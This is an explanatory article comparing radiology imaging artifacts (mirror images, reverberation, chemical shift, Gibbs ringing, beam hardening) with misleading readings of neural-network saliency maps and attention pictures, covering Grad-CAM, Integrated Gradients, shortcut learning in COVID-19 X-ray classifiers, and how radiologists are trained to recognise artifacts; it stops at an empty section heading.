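# Training readers to recognise artifacts in saliency maps and attention pictures: lessons from radiology

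## What imaging artifacts are and what saliency and attention pictures show

In medical imaging, an **artifact** is a feature of an image that comes from the imaging process rather than from the thing being imaged. Some artifacts mimic disease, so radiologists spend part of their training learning which artifact resembles which finding, so that they don't report a false echo as a bleed. People who study neural networks face a similar problem with the pictures, mainly saliency maps and attention pictures, that are meant to show which parts of an input a network relies on. These pictures also contain patterns that come from the method or the input, and readers often mistake them for evidence of how the network works.

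*Mirror-image Artifact of a Cephalhematoma Mimicking an Epidural Hematoma in a Newborn* (Van Snick, Valgaeren and Claikens, 2022) describes a three-day-old baby in a Belgian hospital who had a cephalhematoma, a collection of blood between the skull bone and the membrane that covers it. The birth had needed neither forceps nor suction, and the baby had no neurological symptoms. But ultrasound showed a dark, lens-shaped area beneath the bone, where an epidural hematoma (a bleed between the skull and the outer lining of the brain) would lie. The radiologists tilted the probe, which can expose a false echo, but could not clearly rule out a bleed. After consulting the paediatrician, they ordered a CT scan, which showed the swelling outside the skull and nothing abnormal inside. The bone had reflected the ultrasound beam, so the same collection of blood appeared a second time in the image, inside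 the skull.

Specialists may make this mistake in print. In the letter *Re: Identifying skull fractures after head trauma in infants with ultrasonography*, Bonforte (2025) argues that the "subdural hematoma" marked with arrows in a published figure was a mirror image of the swollen tissue above the bone. Bonforte offers no second scan to test this claim.

The misreading on the AI side dates from the pandemic. In *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection*, Okolo, Katsigiannis and colleagues (2021) trained networks to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other viral pneumonia and healthy. The best reached 98.04 per cent accuracy. They then laid heat maps over four X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Because the heat lay over the lungs, they concluded that one can "be confident" that the network relies on the lungs, and not on artefacts in the images or on where the images came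 from.

The origin of the 2,905 X-rays was a serious worry, because they came from several collections and only 219 showed COVID-19. If one diagnosis comes mostly from one collection, a network can score well by recognising the collection. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task, is called a **shortcut**. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, had already tested how easily a network can do this. They blacked out the centre of each X-ray, including most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify the source collection. They used four collections, three of which also supplied images for Okolo and colleagues' dataset. For every pair of collections, the network reached an AUC of 0.92 or more. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups (0.5 is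 guessing, 1 is perfect).

This experiment shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the 2021 network used it. Okolo and colleagues did test their network on outside images, and it recognised 234 of 243 cases. But all 243 were COVID-19 cases, so a network that labels every unfamiliar image COVID-19 would also have done well. When Maguolo and Nanni tested a COVID-19 detector on a collection not used in training, it labelled nearly everything COVID-19. The argument therefore relied heavily on the heat maps, and whether they could support it depends on what such a map measures.

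### Pictures computed under assumptions

A scanner measures echoes, radio signals or X-ray absorption, and a computer calculates an image from the measurements. An ultrasound machine sends out a pulse, times the echo, and places a dot at depth $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the assumed speed of sound in tissue and $t$ is the time between pulse and echo. The formula gives the right depth only if the pulse travelled straight out and back, at the assumed speed, with a single reflection. In the newborn, part of the beam bounced between the skull and the blood collection before it returned, so its echo arrived late and the machine plotted it too deep.

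The echo was real and the arithmetic was correct, but an assumption about the path had failed. Because an artifact comes from a failed assumption, it recurs under the same conditions, unlike random noise, and someone who knows which assumption failed can predict how the picture will respond to a change. Van Snick and colleagues list such predictions. A new beam angle may alter a false image, gentle pressure squeezes the true and the false image together, and Doppler ultrasound, which shows moving blood, reveals normal brain circulation inside the supposed bleed.

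A saliency map is also the result of a calculation, and the calculation is usually correct. The reader makes an assumption by treating the number calculated for each part of the input as a measure of that part's importance.

### From a class score to a saliency map

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, or three if the picture is in colour. It passes them through layers that multiply them by stored weights, add up the results and, in many networks, replace negative sums with zero (a step called ReLU). The output is one number per class, called the class score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels of many example images. An **attribution method** scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to the output, and a **saliency map** displays those scores as brightness or colour.

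The simplest method asks how steeply the class score would change if one pixel changed a little. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, define the map as

$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I=I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $I_{ij}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, $I_0$ is the picture under study, and the fraction is the slope of the score with respect to that pixel. For a colour picture, the method keeps the largest of the three slopes. Bright pixels are those that need the least change to affect the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues add that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. This is often reasonable, but it is an assumption about networks and pictures that does not follow from the formula.

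A slope at one point can also miss what happened on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the plain gradient gives the input no credit at all, although the input alone moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral starting input to the actual one:

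$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula, $F$ is the network's output, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input value, $x'$ is the baseline, a neutral input (for pictures, often a black image), and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1. In general, the credits add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

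Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs changes from 0 to 1 when the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to the first input, while a method from the theory of cost sharing, which also satisfies completeness, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. They also report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished faults in the network from faults in the attribution method, or either from side effects of altering the data. Radiologists face a similar problem, because an odd patch in an image may come from the patient or from the machine.

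Grad-CAM, the method behind the COVID-19 heat maps, works inside the network. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of responses, a feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and compute

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

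where $y^c$ is the class score, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, $\alpha_k^c$ is the average slope of the score with respect to that map, and $L^c$ is the heat map. The ReLU discards whatever counts against the class. In the networks they studied, the result has only 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the full picture, so the smooth outlines of a typical overlay come from the enlargement.

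Selvaraju and colleagues describe the heat map as "where the model has to look" to make its decision, a phrase that has since shaped how people read such maps. They also say, more carefully, in the same paper that when the heat falls on a cat, the map doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

In some networks the heat map adds even less than it seems to. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, work through the case of networks that average each feature map and then apply one linear layer. Before negative values drop out, the cells of the map satisfy

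$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

with $M_c(u,v)$ the value in one cell, $HW$ the number of cells, $z_c$ the class score and $b_c$ a constant. The map spreads the class score over the picture. It does give the location of the evidence, but it is no independent measurement of the decision, and a confident false alarm will produce strong heat somewhere as a matter of arithmetic.

### What an attention picture plots

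Language models, and many image models, are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. A transformer treats its input as a row of positions, each holding a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image in the form of a list of numbers. In a component with the name attention head, positions draw information from one another. The head computes three new lists for each position: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value flows across:

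$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions. $QK^T$ contains a match score for every pair of positions, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of one position into **attention weights** $e^{s_j}/\sum_l e^{s_l}$, which are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

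An attention picture plots the weights of a head, as a shaded grid or as lines of varying thickness between words. The network uses these weights in its computation, whereas a saliency score is an estimate computed afterwards. But the picture leaves out $V$, the information being passed along, and everything that later layers do with it. It also shows only a selection of the heads. The original translation model has six encoder layers with one set of eight heads each and six decoder layers with two such sets, which makes 144 grids for a single sentence. Vaswani and colleagues suggested, as a side benefit, that attention could make models more interpretable, and observed that many heads appear to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence. The picture does not show whether a thick line between two words matters for the output.

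### Plausible, faithful, and how the model decides

An explanation is **plausible** if it looks right to a person, and **faithful** if it reflects what the model computed. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, point out that a clinician can judge plausibility by looking, but judging faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the model. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

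A faithful map of a network that uses a shortcut will often look wrong, which can alert readers to the shortcut. For *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), clinicians reviewed 500 Grad-CAM maps from COVID-19 detectors and found that they tended to highlight irrelevant features such as bones and soft tissue. The detectors had AUCs above 0.93 on their own test collection but did far worse on outside images, which was independent evidence of the problem the maps suggested. A more troublesome case is a map that sits neatly on the lesion but reflects little of what the network computed. Aktas and colleagues note that nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by inspection. Researchers rarely check for this. The review cites a count of 179 radiology studies, published between 2016 and early 2021, that included explanations of their networks, and only one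 of them used a formal measure of explanation quality.

A plausible map is not a reliable sign of a correct answer. Chapagai and colleagues examined 303,768 decisions per network, at the hospital that supplied the training images and at sites in California and Hanoi. For each map, they divided the share of heat inside the chest by the chest's share of the picture, so that evenly spread heat scores 1. For their convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct findings and false alarms. The score helped noticeably to separate the two only in Hanoi, and even there the network's own confidence did better. The measure is coarse, since heat on the wrong lung still counts as heat on the chest, but it captures roughly what a reader would see in a quick glance at an overlay.

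Even a perfectly faithful map shows only how the model's output responds when a region changes. Readers tend to conclude that it also shows the **mechanism**, the computation by which the model gets from input to output. But a region contains many properties, and the map doesn't show which of them the model used. For example, the contrast setting of a particular hospital's equipment affects the lungs as well as the rest of the X-ray, so the network of Okolo and colleagues could have used only the lungs and still have recognised the source of the image.

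Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients also cannot distinguish between two networks that give the same output for every input, even if the networks compute it differently. Both methods meet a requirement set by Sundararajan and colleagues that such networks receive the same attributions. For example, one program may multiply two numbers directly, while another squares their sum, subtracts the square of their difference and divides by four. Their outputs and gradients always agree, so a map from either method could not reveal which program produced it.

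Removing a region of an image and watching the output tests sensitivity more directly than viewing a heat map does. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained networks on full chest X-rays and then tested them on altered ones. For all five conditions studied, the networks did better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs visible. This result needs some caution, because the altered images look like nothing in the training data, and signs of some conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, may remain visible outside the lung outline. Still, it suggests that the networks did not rely mainly on the lungs. They evidently used something outside the lungs, but the test does not identify what.

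Some papers still give the maps the stronger reading. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, presents maps from seven attribution methods as demonstrating "clinically meaningful decision localization". Even Aktas and colleagues, who warn against convincing heat maps, elsewhere describe heat maps as indicating where the model looked.

The question is whether, and under what conditions, knowledge of artifact patterns can stop a reader from inferring "this is how the model decides" from "the model is sensitive to this region". The radiologists in the newborn case had three advantages: the supposed bleed did not fit a healthy baby, the false echo belonged to a known type, and a CT scan could settle the doubt. A reader of saliency maps may have a picture that fits every expectation and no second instrument to check it with. Pattern knowledge can help that reader only if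 the artifact shows in the picture itself or in how the picture responds to a test.

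## How radiology catalogues an artifact

Radiologists learn about artifacts largely from published lists that pair a pattern in the image with a way to check it. A useful entry has five parts: the artifact's appearance, the assumption that failed, the **mimic** (the real finding that readers mistake it for), an action that distinguishes the two, and a way to prevent or reduce the artifact.

*Common pitfalls in point-of-care ultrasound* (Blanco and Volpicelli, 2016) describes errors that emergency doctors make at the bedside, their consequences, and how to avoid them. One entry concerns a copy of the liver that appears above the diaphragm, where it resembles consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air). A doctor who mistakes the copy for consolidation may prescribe antibiotics or order a CT scan that the patient doesn't need. The copy has the same texture as the liver, whereas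 real consolidation comes with fluid around the lung and often with visible air in the airways. The entry gives the cause in one sentence about a highly reflective surface. That is enough for this case, but a doctor who also knows which imaging assumption failed can recognise the same fault in an organ that the list leaves out.

Five common scanner artifacts fit the form as follows.

| Artifact | Appearance | Failed assumption | Mimic | Action that tells them apart | Remedy |
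|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation (ultrasound) | Evenly spaced parallel lines that fade with depth | Each echo comes from a single reflection | Blood around the kidney; a torn aorta | Change the beam angle; check whether the line moves independently | A more oblique angle or another viewing position |
| Mirror image (ultrasound) | A copy of a structure behind a strong reflector | Sound travels straight out and back | Bleeding inside the skull; an abscess in bone; consolidated lung | Change the beam angle; press gently; look for blood flow | A view that avoids the reflector |
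| Truncation ringing (MRI) | Dark and bright bands beside a sharp edge | The measured wave patterns describe the whole picture | Poor blood supply to the inner heart wall | Scan at a finer resolution, which narrows the bands | Finer resolution; filtering |
| Chemical shift (MRI) | Fat displaced in one direction, with a dark or bright rim | Hydrogen in fat and in water sends the same frequency | A torn aorta | Swap the encoding directions | Higher bandwidth; fat suppression |
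| Beam hardening (CT) | Dark bands between dense objects | The X-ray beam keeps the same mix of energies | A stroke in the brainstem | Change the path or the energy of the beam | Metal filters; software correction |

### Ultrasound: echoes at the wrong depth

An ultrasound machine calculates an echo's depth as $d = ct/2$, where $t$ is the round-trip time and $c$ is the speed of sound, assumed to be 1,540 metres per second (Di Serafino, Iacobellis and colleagues, 2022, *Common and Uncommon Errors in Emergency Ultrasound*). Sound travels through fat more slowly, at about 1,450 metres per second, so echoes from behind 30 mm of fat arrive late and the machine plots them about 2 mm too deep. One liver scan in the paper shows an apparent step in the diaphragm, probably because of fatty patches in the liver.

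Reverberation occurs when sound travels at the speed the machine assumes but takes a longer path. Suppose two parallel reflectors lie 5 mm apart. Some of the sound that reaches the deeper one bounces up to the shallower one and down again before it returns to the probe. The detour adds 10 mm, or about 6.5 microseconds. Half of that delay times 1,540 metres per second is 5 mm, so the machine draws a false line 5 mm below the deeper reflector. Each further bounce adds another line at the same spacing, and the lines get fainter because some of the sound escapes each time. The face of the probe can also act as the upper reflector. *Lung ultrasound*, a guide to scanning breathless patients, explains that the spacing then equals the distance from the probe to the structure.

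Di Serafino and colleagues show a right kidney with reverberation echoes from the abdominal wall lying across its edge. The echoes look like a subcapsular hematoma, blood trapped between the kidney and its capsule, which is plausible in an injured patient. Changing the beam angle exposes the artifact, because reverberation requires the beam to strike two facing surfaces squarely. At a slant, the sound bounces away from the probe and the echoes disappear, while a real hematoma stays visible beside the kidney.

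The same fault can imitate an aortic dissection, a tear that lets blood into the wall of the body's main artery and leaves a loose flap of lining inside it. The strongly reflecting wall of the aorta produces a fainter copy of itself further from the probe, and the copy looks like a flap. *Echocardiographic Evaluation of the Thoracic Aorta* recommends two checks. The first is M-mode, which records movement along a single line. A false flap moves exactly as the aortic wall does, while a real one moves independently. The second is colour Doppler, which shows blood flow passing straight through a false flap, whereas a real flap separates two channels with different flow. The Doppler check can fail because a channel full of clotted blood may show no flow.

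*Recognition of Ultrasound Artifact Mimicking Pulmonary Artery Dissection* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which 55 per cent of patients with suspected aortic dissection had artifacts that doctors needed to distinguish from the flap of a real dissection. Wu and colleagues collected similar artifacts in the pulmonary artery, which carries blood to the lungs. They saw suspicious lines in 18 patients and reported on the 10 in whom surgery or a CT scan had confirmed that the artery was intact. Most of the lines changed with the viewing position, and some extended beyond the artery or even the heart, which no real flap could do. However, none of the ten patients had a dissection, so the study could not measure how well these signs separate artifacts from real flaps. The cause is also uncertain. Possible causes include stray sound at the edges of the beam, reflections between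 the artery and the thymus gland, and overlap from neighbouring structures. A catalogue entry can therefore offer a usable check before anyone knows what causes the artifact, although its users then have less reason to expect the check to work in a new setting.

The same arithmetic gives the position of the copy in a mirror image like the newborn's. Suppose the reflector lies 20 mm below the probe and a blood collection lies at 15 mm, 5 mm in front of the reflector. Some sound travels 20 mm down to the reflector, 5 mm back to the blood, 5 mm to the reflector again and 20 mm up to the probe. This 50 mm round trip corresponds to a depth of 25 mm, so a copy appears 5 mm behind the reflector. In general, the copy lies as far behind the mirror as the original lies in front (Groves, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *Introduction to neonatologist-performed echocardiography*).

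*A Case of a Mirror Image Artifact in the Forearm* (Dewilde and Brys, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man whose elbow had struck an opponent's teeth in a basketball game. Four days later he had a fever and a swollen elbow. Ultrasound showed an abscess of about 13 millilitres next to the bone, and the first report noted a suspected extension into the bone. A staff radiologist then recognised the supposed extension as a mirror image. The case report mentions no CT or MRI scan to confirm this, so the radiologist relied on knowledge of the pattern.

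Published accounts disagree on how a change of angle affects a mirror image. Di Serafino and colleagues write that the copy will disappear when the beam meets the reflector obliquely, while Dewilde and Brys write that it may. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall?* (van Schaik and van Wissen, 2020) instead identifies a mirror image by its remaining an exact copy despite a change of angle. The patient in that paper had a stent graft inside an aortic aneurysm, and the hardened wall of the aneurysm reflected a nearby artery. The copy looked like an endoleak, a leak of blood into the space around the graft. These accounts are compatible if the shape of the reflector matters. A tilt removes the copy only if it stops sound from reaching the original by way of the reflector, and a broad or curved reflector may still direct sound there. A suspicious structure that remains visible after a tilt may therefore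 still be false, which is consistent with the case of the newborn whose supposed bleed remained uncertain until the CT scan.

The pressure test does not depend on the angle. Like the false flap in the aorta, the copy has no motion of its own, so it shifts whenever the contents of the abscess do. A doctor may also be able to avoid the reflector. In the dispute over the infant's skull, Bonforte notes that ultrasound through the fontanelle, the soft gap between the skull bones, can show a bleed under the bone.

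### MRI: frequencies at the wrong position

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnetic field and records radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in the patient's body, mostly in water and fat. A stronger field raises the frequency of these signals. The scanner makes the field slightly stronger towards one side of the body, so a signal's frequency shows where it came from along that direction, called the frequency-encoding direction. To locate signals along the direction at right angles, called the phase-encoding direction, the scanner repeats the measurement many times with small changes to the field.

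**Chemical shift** arises because hydrogen in fat responds at a slightly lower frequency than hydrogen in water, by about 3.5 parts per million. At 1.5 tesla, a common field strength, hydrogen in water sends at about 63.9 megahertz, so the difference is

$$\Delta f = 3.5\times10^{-6}\times 63.9\ \text{MHz}\approx 224\ \text{Hz}$$

The scanner locates the fat only by its frequency, so it draws the fat in the wrong place. The fat moves by one pixel if each pixel covers 224 Hz, and by two pixels if each covers 112 Hz. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance artefacts*, a review of heart imaging, uses a slightly lower difference between fat and water of 210 Hz, which doubles to 420 Hz at 3 tesla. The picture is too bright where the displaced fat overlaps water, and a dark gap remains where the fat has moved away.

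Fat lies next to the wall of the aorta, where this rim can resemble a dissection. The review shows the same chest twice, with the frequency-encoding direction first horizontal and then vertical. The rims move to different sides of the aorta, while the aorta stays in place. Swapping the direction turns the error by 90 degrees but does not remove it. The operator can shrink it by raising the bandwidth (more hertz per pixel), which makes the picture noisier, or by suppressing the signal from fat.

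The direction of displacement also helps identify an artifact. According to *Differentiating CSF flow artifacts from pathology*, moving fluid, such as the liquid around the brain and spinal cord, produces ghost copies mainly along the phase-encoding direction, with a spacing that depends on the rhythm of the movement. Swapping the phase- and frequency-encoding directions moves these ghosts to the other axis.

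The same difference in frequency also causes an artifact that a swap does not move. Signals from fat and water drift in and out of step, and with a difference of 210 Hz they first oppose each other after half a cycle, about 2.4 milliseconds. In some types of scan, a pixel that contains both fat and water then goes dark, and a thin black outline appears around organs. This outline depends on when the signal is measured, not on how frequency is translated into position, so the check is to change the timing. If the entry read only "fat can cause dark lines", a reader would not know whether to try the swap or change the timing.

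**Truncation ringing**, or Gibbs ringing, has a mathematical cause. The scanner measures a set of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and a Fourier transform adds them up to make the picture. A perfectly sharp edge would need infinitely many patterns, but the scan has to end, so the finest ones are missing. For an edge between brightness 0 and brightness 1, the sum of the first $N$ patterns is

$$f_N(x)=\frac12+\frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

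where $x$ is the distance from the edge. On the bright side the sum rises to about 1.09 before it settles, and on the dark side it dips to about −0.09. The peak lies at $x=\pi/2N$. Doubling the number of patterns therefore brings the peak twice as close to the edge but makes it no lower: the error stays at about 9 per cent of the difference in brightness.

The most troublesome edge is the one between blood and muscle in the heart. To check the heart muscle's blood supply, doctors inject a contrast agent and take a rapid series of pictures as it arrives. Blood in the left chamber turns very bright, the muscle around it stays darker, and any region with poor supply stays darkest. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance artefacts* simulates blood three times as bright as muscle. If the values are 300 and 100, the error is 9 per cent of the difference, or 18, so healthy muscle next to the chamber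 appears at 82 instead of 100. This produces a dark rim where a shortage of blood often shows first. *Variability of myocardial perfusion dark rim Gibbs artifacts due to sub-pixel shifts* describes the rim as a well-known complication for diagnosis.

A scan with smaller pixels would make a ringing band proportionally thinner, while a real defect would keep its width in millimetres. But smaller pixels take longer to scan, and there is little time between heartbeats. Readers can also watch how the rim changes over the series. Once the contrast agent has passed and the blood has dimmed to, say, 150, the error falls to 4.5, which noise easily hides. A real defect may fade too, though usually more slowly, so fading alone doesn't show that the rim is an artifact.

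Correctly identifying a dark band as an artifact does not establish its cause, because heart motion during the scan can produce dark bands at the same edge as ringing. Motion bands also depend on contrast and vanish after the contrast agent has passed, though they are typically darker than bands from ringing alone. Changing the order of measurement distinguishes the two causes, because motion produces a displaced ghost of the edge instead of a rim when the scanner collects the coarse patterns first. The cause matters for the remedy, since finer pixels lengthen the scan and can make motion artifacts worse.

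Specialists disagree about whether to correct ringing or teach people to recognise it. Filtering smooths the bands but also blurs the picture, and *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance artefacts* suggests that it may be better to rely on experts who can recognise the artifact in heart scans. *DSC Perfusion MRI Artefact Reduction Strategies*, which covers another type of blood-flow scan, recommends correction for all MRI data. The case for training is strongest where correction would destroy detail the reader needs.

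### CT: beams that change on the way

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and measures how much gets through. For X-rays of a single energy, the intensity $I$ after a thickness $x$ of uniform material follows from the starting intensity $I_0$:

$$-\ln\frac{I}{I_0}=\mu x$$

Here $\mu$ is the attenuation coefficient, a measure of how strongly the material weakens the beam. Doubling the thickness should double the value, and the computer uses this rule to work out the density at each point. But real beams contain a mix of energies, and dense material removes the lower-energy rays first. The beam that emerges is "harder", meaning that a larger share of its rays pass easily through whatever comes next.

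If half the rays in a beam have an attenuation coefficient of 1.0 per centimetre of bone and the other half 0.5, about 49 per cent of the beam remains after 1 cm. The negative natural logarithm of that fraction is 0.72. If this value grew in proportion to thickness, it would be 2.88 at 4 cm. It is actually 2.57, because almost none of the rays with the higher coefficient get through that much bone, and the rest are absorbed more slowly. The bone therefore appears less dense than it is, and the error grows with its thickness.

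A dark band can appear between two dense bones because a ray that crosses both is weakened less than the computer's calculation assumes from the rays that cross only one. The computer therefore makes the tissue between the bones too dark. At the base of the skull, the band often crosses the brainstem between the dense bones that contain the inner ears, where it can resemble a stroke. Unlike a stroke, the band follows a line between the bones rather than the territory of a blood vessel, and it moves or fades if the operator tilts the head so that fewer rays cross both bones. To reduce the effect, manufacturers use metal filters that remove the lowest-energy rays before they reach the patient, and software that estimates the remaining error.

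Motion breaks a different assumption, that all the views show the body in the same position. *Aortic Pseudo-dissection* reports on a patient with severe asthma whose heart was racing after repeated doses of medication. Her CT scan appeared to show a dissection where the aorta leaves the heart, and doctors prepared an emergency operation. Just before surgery, an ultrasound from inside the gullet showed no dissection flap, and they cancelled the operation. A CT scan synchronised with the heartbeat can prevent this artifact because it collects its views at the same point of each beat.

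The ultrasound examination that rescued this patient can also produce false flaps, but it was a valuable check because its errors have different causes from those of CT. For example, a racing heart that blurs a CT scan does not create an extra reflection in an ultrasound picture. Two instruments whose errors have different causes are unlikely to show the same false flap in the same place.

### What a change of settings can prove

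All these checks work because an artifact changes when the operator alters the conditions that produced it, while the patient's body stays the same. Swapping two encoding directions does not rotate the aorta by 90 degrees, and using smaller pixels does not make a weak patch of heart muscle thinner. The strongest checks also predict how much the artifact will change. If doubling the bandwidth halves the displacement of a rim, the evidence for chemical shift is much stronger than if the rim merely looks different on the second scan.

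Without such a prediction, a change in the image proves little, because real anatomy can also look different after an adjustment. Di Serafino and colleagues show a healthy Achilles tendon that turns dark, as if damaged, when the beam no longer strikes its fibres at a right angle. Groves and colleagues warn of a similar effect in the heart. When the beam runs almost parallel to the thin wall between the two lower chambers, little sound returns and the wall appears to have a hole in it. A different angle makes the wall visible again. They advise viewing any unusual object from several directions, which is good advice if the viewer knows what each direction should show.

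A new setting can also create new artifacts. In the chest scan with swapped encoding directions, the patient's arms appeared inside the chest because they lay outside the field of view in a direction where the scan could no longer accommodate them. In another series in *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance artefacts*, the operator retuned the scanner in steps of 50 Hz to move a dark band out of the heart. The band moved as expected, but by the third step another was approaching the heart from the opposite side.

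Researchers who work on specimens can check a scan against the tissue itself. *An In Vitro Study of the Intervertebral Disc Structure* scanned spinal discs, repeated the scans with the encoding direction changed to look for chemical shift, and then compared the images with photographs of the discs cut open. The photographs could reveal errors that nobody had thought of, as well as the known type that the repeat scans were meant to expose. Doctors rarely have that option, and depend on a catalogue that other people built from cases checked against an operation, a second scan or a specimen. A catalogue for saliency maps would need a comparable supply of cases in which someone knows the right answer.

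### Artifacts that help diagnosis

An artifact misrepresents the place where it appears, but it can carry correct information about its cause. In an ultrasound image, a gallstone reflects most of the sound that hits it, so the tissue behind it returns few echoes and appears as a dark stripe, or shadow, even though the tissue is still there. The shadow shows that the bright object above it strongly reflects or absorbs sound, which helps to distinguish a stone from a polyp, a soft growth that usually casts no shadow. A machine that filled in the shadow would show the tissue more accurately but would be less useful for finding stones.

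The comet tail is a reverberation between surfaces so close together that the lines merge into a tapering streak. According to *Cosmic Signs in Radiology* (Jabbour, El Alam and colleagues, 2025), a comet tail in the gallbladder wall points to cholesterol crystals and adenomyomatosis, a benign thickening of the wall, and one in the thyroid points to harmless nodules. In an injured patient, comet tails from the lung surface make a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) less likely. Jabbour and colleagues also describe twinkling, a flicker of false colours in a Doppler picture, which can reveal fragments of kidney stones. Some radiologists also use artifacts to guide their instruments. *Artifacts in Musculoskeletal Ultrasonography* notes that reverberation from a needle helps to locate its tip during an injection.

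Readers need more than a name based on appearance to interpret such a sign. Radiologists use "comet tail" for both an ultrasound artifact and a CT sign, but in CT the tail is real anatomy. In the pelvis, for example, it is a vein leading to a small calcified spot, and it suggests that the spot is not a stone in the ureter.

A useful artifact may not measure the defect it reveals. In some MRI films of the heart, turbulent blood loses signal, so a leaking valve produces a dark jet. Some doctors have used this jet to judge how severe a valve defect is. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance artefacts* urges caution, because the size of the dark area also depends on scan settings and may not match the severity of a narrowed valve.

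Lung ultrasound relies on artifacts more than most examinations do, since air blocks the view of the lung itself. Sound bouncing between the probe and the lung surface produces horizontal reverberations called A-lines, which doctors take as a sign of air beneath the surface. *Lung ultrasound* stresses that the lines show only a strong reflector and have no clinical meaning by themselves. A healthy lung and a pneumothorax can both produce them, so doctors also check for sliding, the movement of the lung surface with each breath.

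Cao, Sun and Baston (2025), in *Rib Reverberation*, found that another artifact can look like A-lines, which are themselves a useful artifact. While scanning a 77-year-old woman with failing lungs, they saw two evenly spaced lines beneath a rib, where they expected a plain shadow. A beginner could have mistaken these lines for A-lines and concluded that the area was air-filled lung. Since a rib does not slide with the breath, the beginner could then have diagnosed a pneumothorax. Cao and colleagues advise locating the ribs first and then confirming the lung by its movement. They later saw the same pattern on another manufacturer's machine, so it was not specific to one device. They searched the literature back to 1975 and found no clear description of these widely spaced lines under ribs, though one published picture of a normal lung showed them without comment.

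## How well people learn to recognise artifacts in medical images

Certifying bodies require radiologists and ultrasound operators to know about artifacts, but researchers have rarely tested how well people recognise them or whether teaching helps. A survey and a small trial suggest that qualified staff often mistake or misname artifacts and that teaching can improve their test results. Research on how novices learn to recognise disease is better, and some of it is relevant to teaching people about artifacts.

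### What examinations require

The American Board of Radiology certifies radiologists in the United States. In its physics study guide, ABR (2023), the board expects candidates to recognise artifacts, separate them from real findings, and advise the staff who run the scanner on how to reduce them. One sample question shows an ultrasound image with an arrow and asks which of four artifacts the arrow marks. Another points to a streak in a CT image of the head and asks for its most likely cause. In both questions the candidate, unlike a radiologist at work, is told where to look and that the pattern is an artifact.

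In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance for the First FRCR Examination* (2020) includes recognising artifacts, and knowing how to remove them or reduce their impact, among the 14 learning outcomes for the physics paper. Trainees should pass this examination in their first year. The committee that sets the paper writes multiple true/false questions, according to the College's *First FRCR Examination Committee (Physics) (Clinical Radiology)*. This format is better suited to testing knowledge of causes and remedies than to testing whether a trainee would notice an artifact unprompted.

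Sonographers, who carry out ultrasound examinations, need to respond to an artifact while the patient is still there. Inteleos' *Sonography Principles and Instrumentation Examination Content Outline* (2026) therefore requires them to modify an examination when they see reverberation or shadowing. This task falls under a part of the test worth 23 per cent, and Doppler artifacts fall under another worth 34 per cent. Both parts cover many other topics, and the outline gives artifacts no separate weight, so it is unclear how much of a candidate's score depends on them.

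Hospitals also set their own training goals. University of Illinois Chicago's *LO Abdominal Body Imaging* (2025), for example, includes a goal for residents (doctors in specialist training) to recognise early on when motion has made a CT scan inadequate.

### How often practitioners take an artifact for disease

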